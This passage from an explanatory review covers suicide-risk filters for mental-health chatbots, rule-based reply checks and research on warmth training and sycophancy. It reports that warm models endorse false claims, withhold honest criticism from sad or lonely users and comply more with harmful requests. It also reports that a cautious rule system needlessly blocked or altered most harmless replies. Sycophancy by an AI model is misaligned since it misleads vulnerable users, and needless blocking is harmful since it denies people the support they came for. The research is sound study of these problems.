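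The choice of safe messages can greatly affect the results. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages. The filter had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. OpenAI's general moderation model had a higher specificity, 0.999, but a sensitivity of only 0.419, so it missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages.

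However, the safe messages in that test covered topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, and 91% of the crisis messages were explicit. Telling "I want to kill myself" from a question about a bill is much easier than judging whether someone in despair is in danger. On a separate set of 794 messages written by people, the Verily filter's sensitivity remained high at 0.982, but its specificity fell to 0.859. OpenAI's model did far better on these messages than on the simulated ones, with a sensitivity of 0.882 and a specificity of 0.899.

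Indirect language is also harder to detect. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open-source classifier that had near-perfect results on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded cases.

### Why most alarms are false

When danger is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the same share of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the classifier correctly flags 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

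| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 49,925 | 948,575 | 998,500 |
| Total | 51,275 | 948,725 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 51,275 alarms (2.6%) are correct. The classifier is still useful, because a flagged user is about 18 times as likely to be at risk as the average user. But at five minutes per alarm, the company would need about 107 full-time reviewers for every million users. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly visitors.

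Nelson and colleagues made a similar calculation, assuming that 2% of messages involve a crisis. If the Verily filter performed as it did on the simulated messages, 71.6% of its alarms would be correct. With its lower specificity on the human-written messages, only about 12% would be. They conclude that the filter should be a screening tool and that people should review its alarms.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms before they reach a person. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a newer Sword Health design in which a reasoning model, called the pass-gate, re-examines every message that the classifier flags. On one public dataset, they found that adding the pass-gate raised specificity from 0.900 to 0.984, while sensitivity fell only from 0.888 to 0.877. In the example of a million users, those figures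 would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.3% to 7.6%, so most alarms would still be false.

How the chatbot responds to an alarm therefore matters as much as how often the alarm is right. The 49,925 people who were not at risk lose very little if the chatbot asks them a kind, direct question, but if it ends the conversation, they lose the support they came for.

### Using an alarm to guide the reply

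The Sword Health design takes the gentler approach of letting the model write its own reply after an alarm. Once the pass-gate confirms a risk, the software adds a crisis protocol to the model's instructions, a step Areias and colleagues call protocol injection. The protocol draws on standard clinical tools for assessing suicide risk and planning for safety.

They tested it with two models, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, in conversations with simulated users based on real online posts. Each conversation ran normally until the first confirmed alarm, then split into two versions, one with the protocol and one without, so differences after that point came mainly from the safety software. Five licensed psychologists, who did not know there were two versions, rated the replies in conversations where they saw a risk.

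With the protocol, the estimated chance of a proper response to the risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen. Most of the improvement came from a drop in replies that did too little. The psychologists also rated how well each reply preserved rapport. These ratings improved modestly for Qwen and did not change significantly for GPT-5-chat, so the protocol did not make the replies noticeably colder.

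Detection was less precise. The system recognized 92% of the risky conversations at some point, but in about 35% of them it did so at least one turn later than the psychologists. When more than one psychologist saw a risk, they chose the same turn in only 61% of conversations. The system also raised an alarm in about 15% of the safe conversations. Nobody rated the replies in those conversations, so the study doesn't show how the protocol affected people who did not need it.

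Evidence from real users is rarer. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes Ash, examined 20,000 randomly chosen Ash sessions from September and December 2025. A language model picked out 800 sessions that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. If all 456 flags were correct, the classifier caught 85% of the known cases, and any false alarms among them would lower that figure.

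In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot had given crisis resources without prompting from the classifier. The other three cases involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how strong the urge was. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognized the code from the earlier conversation and offered help. These results are good evidence for having two independent layers, although there may have been other cases that the language model did not pick out for review.

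### Recognizing a harmful reply

Checking the chatbot's side of the conversation is a different task, and general moderation systems seem to do it badly. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three of these systems on 258 transcripts of conversations between human counsellors and clients, and compared the systems' flags with labels from two human annotators. Of the transcripts, 104 were examples of poor counselling.

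OpenAI's moderation system caught 9% of the harmful counsellor replies, Google's ShieldGemma caught 3%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 34%. But Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only 0.51, and guessing would give 0.50. This implies that it also flagged about a third of the acceptable replies. About 90% of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers much of what counsellors normally do.

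Kim and colleagues also trained a small Mistral model on expert ratings of mental-health answers. It flagged 51% of the harmful replies but also many harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58.

The study may be somewhat unfair to the general systems. The annotators worked from OpenAI's categories, such as harassment, violence and self-harm, but the results are for replies that were "toxic or inappropriate" in counselling. A dismissive or bossy reply can be bad counselling without fitting any of those categories. Still, a developer who relied on one of these systems to check a therapy chatbot could miss such replies for the same reason.

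### Rules that clinicians can inspect

Another approach is to write down exactly what a reply must and must not contain. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, drafted four checks from published guidelines. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology then corrected and finalized them:

- **Crisis resources:** if the message indicates a crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include 988 or 911, the US crisis line and emergency number.
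- **Referral:** if the severity is moderate or higher, the reply must suggest contacting a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
- **Medication:** the reply must not give a dose, or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- **Non-reinforcement:** in a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour. It may always validate the emotion.

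The software first establishes sixteen facts, seven about the user's message and nine about the reply. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, supplies fifteen of them by answering questions such as whether the user mentions a lethal method. A plain text search for 988 or 911 supplies the sixteenth. The software then applies fixed rules to the facts, so the same facts always lead to the same result.

For example, the severity is "crisis" if any of four danger signals is present. Otherwise, it is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how badly the person is functioning. The crisis-resource rule is:

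violation = (severity is crisis OR context is self-harm) AND the reply contains neither 988 nor 911

Suppose the chatbot tells the sleepless user, "That sounds unbearable. Please call a crisis line tonight." If the facts include a danger signal, this reply breaks the rule because it gives no number, and the software replaces it. If the reply gave 988 but did not suggest a professional, the software would keep it and add a referral line.

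One of the sixteen facts is whether the reply validates the user's emotion, but no check uses it. A cold reply with a hotline number and a referral would therefore pass, while the warmer reply above would fail.

Lyu and colleagues used Z3, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds in every possible case, to verify seven properties of the rules. One is a clinician's exception that disordered eating alone does not trigger the crisis-resource check. They also tested all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome. Clinicians can change a rule and repeat the proofs within seconds. But the proofs cover only the rules, so if the language model misreads the message, the software will apply the rules to a false fact.

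### Comparing the rules with an LLM judge

A simpler alternative is to give the rules to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies. Lyu and colleagues compared the two methods on 294 exchanges, using the same Llama model and rule text for both. The exchanges came from the dataset used in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots handle crises.

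The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 exchanges, or 35.4%. Of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911, the judge marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. The same model identified a crisis resource in 54 of those 55 when the researchers asked about it as a separate factual question. The rule-based system had an advantage here because the judge did not receive the result of the text search. The judge's labels for those 55 replies were still plainly wrong, and asking it to explain its reasoning barely helped.

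The judge did better in other ways. Of the 81 replies that clinicians labeled as not breaking the crisis-resource rule, the judge wrongly flagged 23 and the rule-based system 39. Each method missed 2 of the 13 real violations. On 50 clearly harmless exchanges, the judge blocked 4 replies and the rules blocked 22. The rule-based system took about 14 seconds per exchange, compared with 4 for the judge. Its advantage is that a developer can trace each result to particular facts and a particular rule, and see what needs fixing.

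### How far the clinicians agreed

The clinicians' labels are themselves uncertain. The two trainees independently rated 94 messages, and Lyu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. If two people both say "no" 95% of the time, they will agree on most cases by chance.

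| Judgement | Agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crisis (seven categories) | 81 of 94 | 0.793 |
| Crisis-resource check is relevant | 80 of 94 | 0.589 |
| Referral check is relevant | 76 of 94 | 0.501 |
| Medication check is relevant | 93 of 94 | 0.883 |
| Non-reinforcement check is relevant | 85 of 94 | 0.723 |
| Exact severity (five levels) | 59 of 94 | 0.512 |

For crisis resources, the trainees agreed on 85% of the messages. The kappa of 0.59 implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement, so they achieved 21 of the 36 percentage points available above chance. They agreed about as often on the type of crisis, but the kappa is higher because, with seven categories, chance agreement was only about 33%. The high figure for medication is uncertain because that check was relevant to only five messages.

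Kim and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.64 on the first 25 transcripts, similar to the figure for crisis resources. As with OpenAI's clinician ratings, this level of agreement limits the precision of any score based on the labels.

Disagreement can also expose an unclear rule. In a pilot with 19 messages, the trainees differed most about crisis resources, partly because it was unclear whether "harm to self" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One of them settled the question in writing, and the researchers added self-harm as a trigger. For most of the 94 messages, though, the final label was the more experienced trainee's, so a different pair of clinicians might have produced different rules.

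### When uncertainty counts as danger

When something is unclear, the rule-based system defaults to the more dangerous possibility. If the language model can't determine whether the user is in crisis, the system treats the user as in crisis. If the model can't determine whether a reply contains a referral, the system treats the referral as missing. The researchers chose this policy, and the clinicians agreed to keep it after seeing its drawbacks.

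Lyu and colleagues measured unnecessary blocking on 500 health prompts from a benchmark. The prompts sound risky, but most of a panel of safety models judged each one harmless. The share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0% after the researchers revised the rules and the questions that the language model answers.

The new rules caused little of this increase. When the researchers applied them to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. The main cause was a reworded question about acute distress. The language model left the answer undetermined in 56 exchanges, and the software treated all 56 as crises and blocked the replies. It also added a referral to another 364 replies, nearly always because the level of distress or impairment was unclear. Only 56 other replies came through unchanged. Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for deployment.

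The alternatives also have drawbacks. Treating unknown facts as harmless would have cut the blocked replies to 24 but could let a real crisis through. Sending every uncertain case to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that the cautious policy catches crises that the alternatives would miss.

### What laws and professional bodies ask for

Several US states now regulate chatbots that people use for support. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. The law sets no standard for tone, so a bare notice with a hotline number would probably satisfy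 the referral requirement.

New York requires companion chatbots to notify users that they are not talking to a person and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Illinois and Nevada ban AI from providing mental-health treatment. Kwesi and colleagues argue that state laws mainly cover products that claim to offer mental-health services and the professionals who use them, and largely leave out general assistants. California's definition may be broader because it depends partly on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

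China's internet regulator proposed more direct intervention in its December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI. If a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Responding only to explicit statements would avoid many false alarms but could miss people like the sleepless user, who never uses the word "suicide".

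Kwesi and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health. General assistants fall outside its oversight because they make no health claims. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee has recommended monitoring products after release, defining harms specific to AI, and providing a route to human help in a crisis. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies they reviewed had explicitly defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot.

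Companies also face pressure from lawsuits. In January 2026, the companion chatbot company Character.AI settled a first group of lawsuits alleging that its products had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Because the cases settled, they did not establish what guardrails a company legally owes its users.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) asks for more than most of these laws, but it is only advice. It calls on developers to detect and interrupt harmful conversations, involve psychologists throughout development, and keep reminding users that they are talking to an AI. It also recommends prompting users to take breaks, limiting the chatbot's memory, and reducing the features that make it seem human. It recommends that policymakers ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and set evidence-based standards for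 every kind of tool that people use for mental health, whatever its maker intended.

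## Does training a chatbot to be warm make it less accurate?

In most experiments so far, making a model sound warmer has also made it less accurate or more agreeable, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth itself. In the best-known study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on warmer versions of ordinary chatbot replies, then compared each with its original on questions with known answers.

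### How the *Nature* study made models warmer

The researchers started with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They sorted these into factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else, and sampled evenly from each group. Including refusals mattered because a model trained only on helpful replies might stop refusing harmful requests. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

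GPT-4o then rewrote every reply. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the earlier preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), gives the instructions. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings, offer reassurance and use "we", while keeping every fact unchanged. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts had not changed.

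They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. To measure warmth, they used a score that works roughly like this:

warmth = log P(reply | "My friend said") − log P(reply | "The stranger said")

P is the probability that GPT-2, a small older language model, gives to the reply after those opening words. A higher score means the reply reads more like something a friend would say. The full measure uses several such relationships, including mentor and examiner. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models from that point. Human raters also found these models' replies warmer.

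The test questions covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). The researchers used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. They reworded the medical exam questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

In an example from *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the University of Oxford's press release for the study, an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified documents supported the claim that he escaped.

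### How much accuracy the models lost

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the question set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After allowing for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.43 points, or about one more wrong answer in every 13 questions.

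The researchers then gave each question an extra sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
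| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| Relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap in error rates between warm and original models was 60% wider when users expressed sadness than on plain questions, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is the most worrying figure for mental-health support, because people who turn to a chatbot in distress will often be sad. The figure for false beliefs needs more care, because warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief. The false belief itself widened the gap by only about 4 points.

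The study's abstract gives a much larger range of 10 to 30 points for the increase in warm models' error rates. The press release repeats this range without the averages. The overall average increase is 7.43 points, and no question set averages more than 8.6. The paper's main text doesn't explain where the range comes from. The range probably describes the worst combinations of model, question set and added sentence, because the losses varied greatly between models. In the chart that compares ways of changing tone, the scale runs to about 6 points for GPT-4o and about 25 for Qwen 32B. The averages are a better guide to what happened on a typical question.

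The increase in errors, measured in percentage points, also depends on how often a model was wrong before warmth training. The statistical model behind the 7.43 figure estimates that warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.53 (e raised to the power 0.4266). With that multiplier, a model that got 20% of answers wrong would get about 28% wrong, and one that got 5% wrong would get about 7.5% wrong. A more accurate model might therefore lose fewer points even if warmth training multiplied its odds of error by the same amount.

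### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, such as by weakening its reasoning. To check for this, the researchers gave the models a broad knowledge test and mathematics problems. Scores barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. General damage or weaker guardrails therefore can't explain most of the errors, although damage may explain some of Llama 8B's.

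Reply length was another possible cause. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter replies were wrong slightly more often. But the difference in length accounts for only about half a percentage point of the increase in errors. Warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 percentage points after adjustment for length.

The researchers also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on "cold" versions of the same conversations, with concise, direct and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models did significantly worse than the cold ones in 79% of the conditions, so their losses can't be explained by fine-tuning on these conversations alone. The comparison doesn't completely isolate warmth, because the cold replies were also more direct.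 Llama 70B improved slightly after cold training, so a cold style may help with factual questions.

Finally, the researchers left the three models' weights unchanged and put the warmth instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy fell again, though by less and not as consistently. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, came when users stated a false belief. Side effects of retraining therefore can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

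### What happens when the replies stay as they were

A more neutral control would train a model on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran this comparison in October 2026, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept the original replies, another used the *Nature* study's warm rewriting, and a third varied the tone by subject.

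Both studies used TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Averaging the changes that Shi and colleagues report on these three sets gives the following results, in percentage points:

| Model | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

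On average, the models lost about as much accuracy when trained on the original replies as when trained on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between training on long chats and testing on single questions. Given their results, some of the loss in small models probably comes from this kind of training and not from warmth. But the average depends heavily on DeepSeek. In the other two models, the warm replies reduced accuracy slightly more than the original ones.

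The study also doesn't overturn the *Nature* result for larger models. Shi and colleagues tested only small models and used about ten times as many conversations as the *Nature* study. In the *Nature* study, cold training did little or no harm to three larger models. Training those models on the original 1,617 conversations with unchanged replies would settle much of the disagreement.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other findings suggest that warmth does reduce accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the *Nature* study's warmth instructions as a system prompt, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. This involved no training, so a mismatch in training data can't have caused the drop. But the effect varied. The same prompt halved Llama 8B's score on medical reasoning but raised its score on mathematics problems from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because any detailed prompt encouraged it to reason.

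They then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples on subjects closer to the tests. Warm training on these examples lowered the three models' scores on the three shared question sets by an average of only 0.6 points. This result may overstate how well the fix works, because most of the examples came from the training portions of the same datasets used for testing, so the models had been trained on similar questions.

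Warm training on the new examples did lower scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it otherwise states. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen3's from 0.31 to 0.22 and DeepSeek's from 0.68 to 0.55. The models trained to vary their tone by subject scored higher than the warm ones, at 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 respectively. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that a warm model can keep its knowledge but be less likely to state it.

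### Why warmth might bring agreement with it

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off but tested neither. One is that models learn it from human writing. People who want to stay on good terms soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other, so a language model trained on their writing learns that friendly phrases and agreement tend to appear together. Training it to use more friendly phrases could then make agreement more likely too.

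The other explanation is that people who rate replies reward agreement during preference training. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports that replies matching a user's stated view often earn higher ratings. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that when people judged a reply more sycophantic, they also tended to judge it more empathetic, though not more trustworthy. Raters asked to pick the more caring reply may therefore often pick the more agreeable one.

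Researchers could test these explanations by training warmth into a model that has had no preference training. Accuracy should fall about as much as in a model that has had it if human writing is the main cause, and less if raters are. All five models in the *Nature* study had already had preference training, so the results fit both explanations.

The rewriting may also have added some agreement, because GPT-4o had itself been through preference training. A check of 50 replies could easily miss such small changes in meaning.

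### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how users' ratings can affect a chatbot after release. OpenAI's first account of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the company, the update combined several changes, including the reward based on users' ratings and others involving memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

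OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the new model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the other results were favourable.

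The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering users, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back a model that has personality problems, even when its metrics are good.

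This episode supports the explanation based on raters, because users' approval was both a training signal and a reason for releasing the update. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because several things changed at once and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that separates the effect of a friendlier tone from that of the new reward.

OpenAI's next attempt at warmth seems to have gone better. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 friendlier after users complained that it was too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes a company post saying that the model would add touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The company described the changes as subtle, so the test results may be weak evidence about a chatbot meant to sound like a close friend.

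### Training on warm replies to difficult users

If models learn to link warmth with compliance because the two appear together in their training data, different data might break the link. In June, Cheung and Yang (2026) tested this idea in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They focused more on safety than factual accuracy, measuring how often four small models complied with harmful requests.

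In most ordinary conversations, a friendly reply also gives the user what they asked for. Cheung and Yang therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to sound low in agreeableness, which here means sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure. GPT-4o then rewrote the chatbot's replies to be warm and calming without giving in to hostility or endorsing harmful ideas. The resulting training data had about 3,000 examples and no safety labels.

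Cheung and Yang compared this with ordinary warmth training on the same source conversations. Ordinary warmth training made two of the four models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The new data improved both of the study's safety measures in all four. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer, but it made two of them colder. Rewriting both sides of the conversations raised all four models' warmth scores, though Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much as they did from ordinary warmth training.

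The method also worked on 1,000 examples of mental-health conversations. Models trained on the new version were safer on both measures than models trained on an ordinary warm version. However, the tests were still harmful requests and attempts to get around the guardrails, not conversations with people in distress.

These results are promising but not very strong. In the main comparison with ordinary warmth training, the drop in compliance with direct harmful requests was statistically significant only for Llama after a correction for testing four models. The scoring was also crude. A program looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted a reply as harmful if it found none. One of the paper's examples of a warm refusal is hardly a refusal. Asked for torture instructions, the model apologizes for not understanding and offers to help if the user explains further.

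Cheung and Yang also used the models' activations, as in the steering methods described earlier, to test whether warmth and compliance correspond to similar directions inside the models. In three of the four original models, the two directions were almost unrelated, with cosines below 0.08 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1). This is evidence that warmth and compliance can be separated. But ordinary warmth training lowered the cosines further in all four models, including the two that became less safe, so the cosines don't explain the loss of safety.

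The study shows that the choice of examples affects how much safety a warm model loses. It didn't repeat the *Nature* study's factual tests, so it doesn't show whether the same approach would protect accuracy. On a general knowledge test, the new training lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

### Personal advice

Questions with known answers are easy to mark, but people seldom ask a therapist that kind of question. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, August 2026) examines this kind of conversation in detail, using seven models with no special warmth training.

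One study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on the post as a story about somebody else, then replied to the same post as a message from the user. When a model had judged the person to be in the wrong, it often withheld that judgement from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 27.7% of such cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%. Shifts in the other direction were rare.

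Part of this difference may come from the instructions. In the first condition, the models were asked to comment on the narrator's behaviour. In the second, they received only the post, so a model might have left out its verdict because nobody asked for one.

The effect of emotion is harder to explain that way, because the researchers compared replies to users with and without a stated mood. Most models held back more criticism when told how the user had recently been feeling. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often became non-committal rather than openly siding with the user. Li and colleagues conclude that people may get the least honest feedback when they most need it.

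Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding emotional sentences to factual questions made models more honest on the 125-question test in every comparison, and slightly less sycophantic. But medical reasoning usually got worse, and Llama sometimes answered an emotional medical question by referring the user to crisis services. Emotion therefore doesn't make every model more likely to agree with the user on every task.

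The effect of a warm character also differs between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable characters in 13 models with public weights. Agreeable characters made some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, much more sycophantic, but they had little or no effect on others and made some less sycophantic.

### Whether newer models still face the trade-off

The five models in the *Nature* study are old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers used one simple fine-tuning method. Large developers can reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of kind disagreement, including replies by skilled therapists. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest both approaches and say their findings may not apply to every way of making a model warm.

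Developers still report some tension between warmth and accuracy. Anthropic tested whether its Claude 4.5 models could change course when they took over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 only 10%. The company attributes these results to a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. Yet Opus did very well on another sycophancy test in which it handled the conversation from the beginning.

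Targeted training seems to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The company built practice conversations from the ways users had pushed back, and trained its next models on them. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The models also differed in many other ways, so Anthropic doesn't claim the new data caused the whole improvement.

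The broadest test of recent models comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. A language model played users who pressed a mistaken or one-sided view over five messages. Another model graded the chatbot's replies separately for sycophancy and for whether they accurately acknowledged what the user had shared. Kindness alone therefore didn't count as sycophancy, and a correct but cold reply couldn't earn full marks.

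The researchers tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that put accuracy first. They also tried a third prompt on four of the models, which asked for accuracy and for recognition of the user's feelings. The table shows how often two of these models failed:

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Poor acknowledgement of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
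| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both aims | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both aims | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

These rates are higher than users would normally see, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to make a model fail. The differences between prompts are more informative. Asking only for accuracy made all eight models less sycophantic but also worse at acknowledging users, significantly so in five of them. Asking for both accuracy and acknowledgement avoided most of this decline. Nearly all the sycophantic failures (94%) came after the chatbot's first reply, so single-question tests, including those in the *Nature* study, would miss many of them.

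Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the third prompt by hand to score well on their own grading rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even with this tuning, all four models were 5 to 18 percentage points more sycophantic under the third prompt than under the accuracy prompt.

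## When does a supportive reply make a person worse?

The warm models in the *Nature* study got facts wrong. But a comforting reply can be accurate and still leave a person worse off if it strengthens whatever keeps their problem going. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this a "Vulnerability Amplifying Interaction Loop". They had a language model play people with five kinds of psychological difficulty in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Risk was highest when normally supportive behaviour reinforced the simulated user's difficulty. Simulated users in good mental health made the same six kinds of request and received less worrying replies.

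### Reassurance in OCD and health anxiety

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, frightening thoughts and feel driven to act to relieve the anxiety. Someone who fears having left the gas on may keep asking their partner whether it is off. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains why the answer helps only briefly. Being told the gas is off lowers the person's anxiety and passes some of the responsibility to the partner, but the person never learns that the feared disaster wouldn't have happened anyway. The relief also makes them more likely to ask next time. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* adds that many people then doubt whether the reassurance was sincere or good enough, and ask again.

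People with health anxiety similarly seek reassurance about their symptoms. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* found that both groups had trouble resisting reassurance, but significantly fewer of the health-anxious patients reported seeking support, meaning help to bear the fear rather than reassurance aimed at removing it.

In exposure and response prevention, the standard behavioural treatment for OCD, the client faces the trigger and resists the compulsion until the urge becomes easier to bear. A therapist won't confirm for the fifth time that the gas is off, but might ask what would help the client get through the next ten minutes without an answer.

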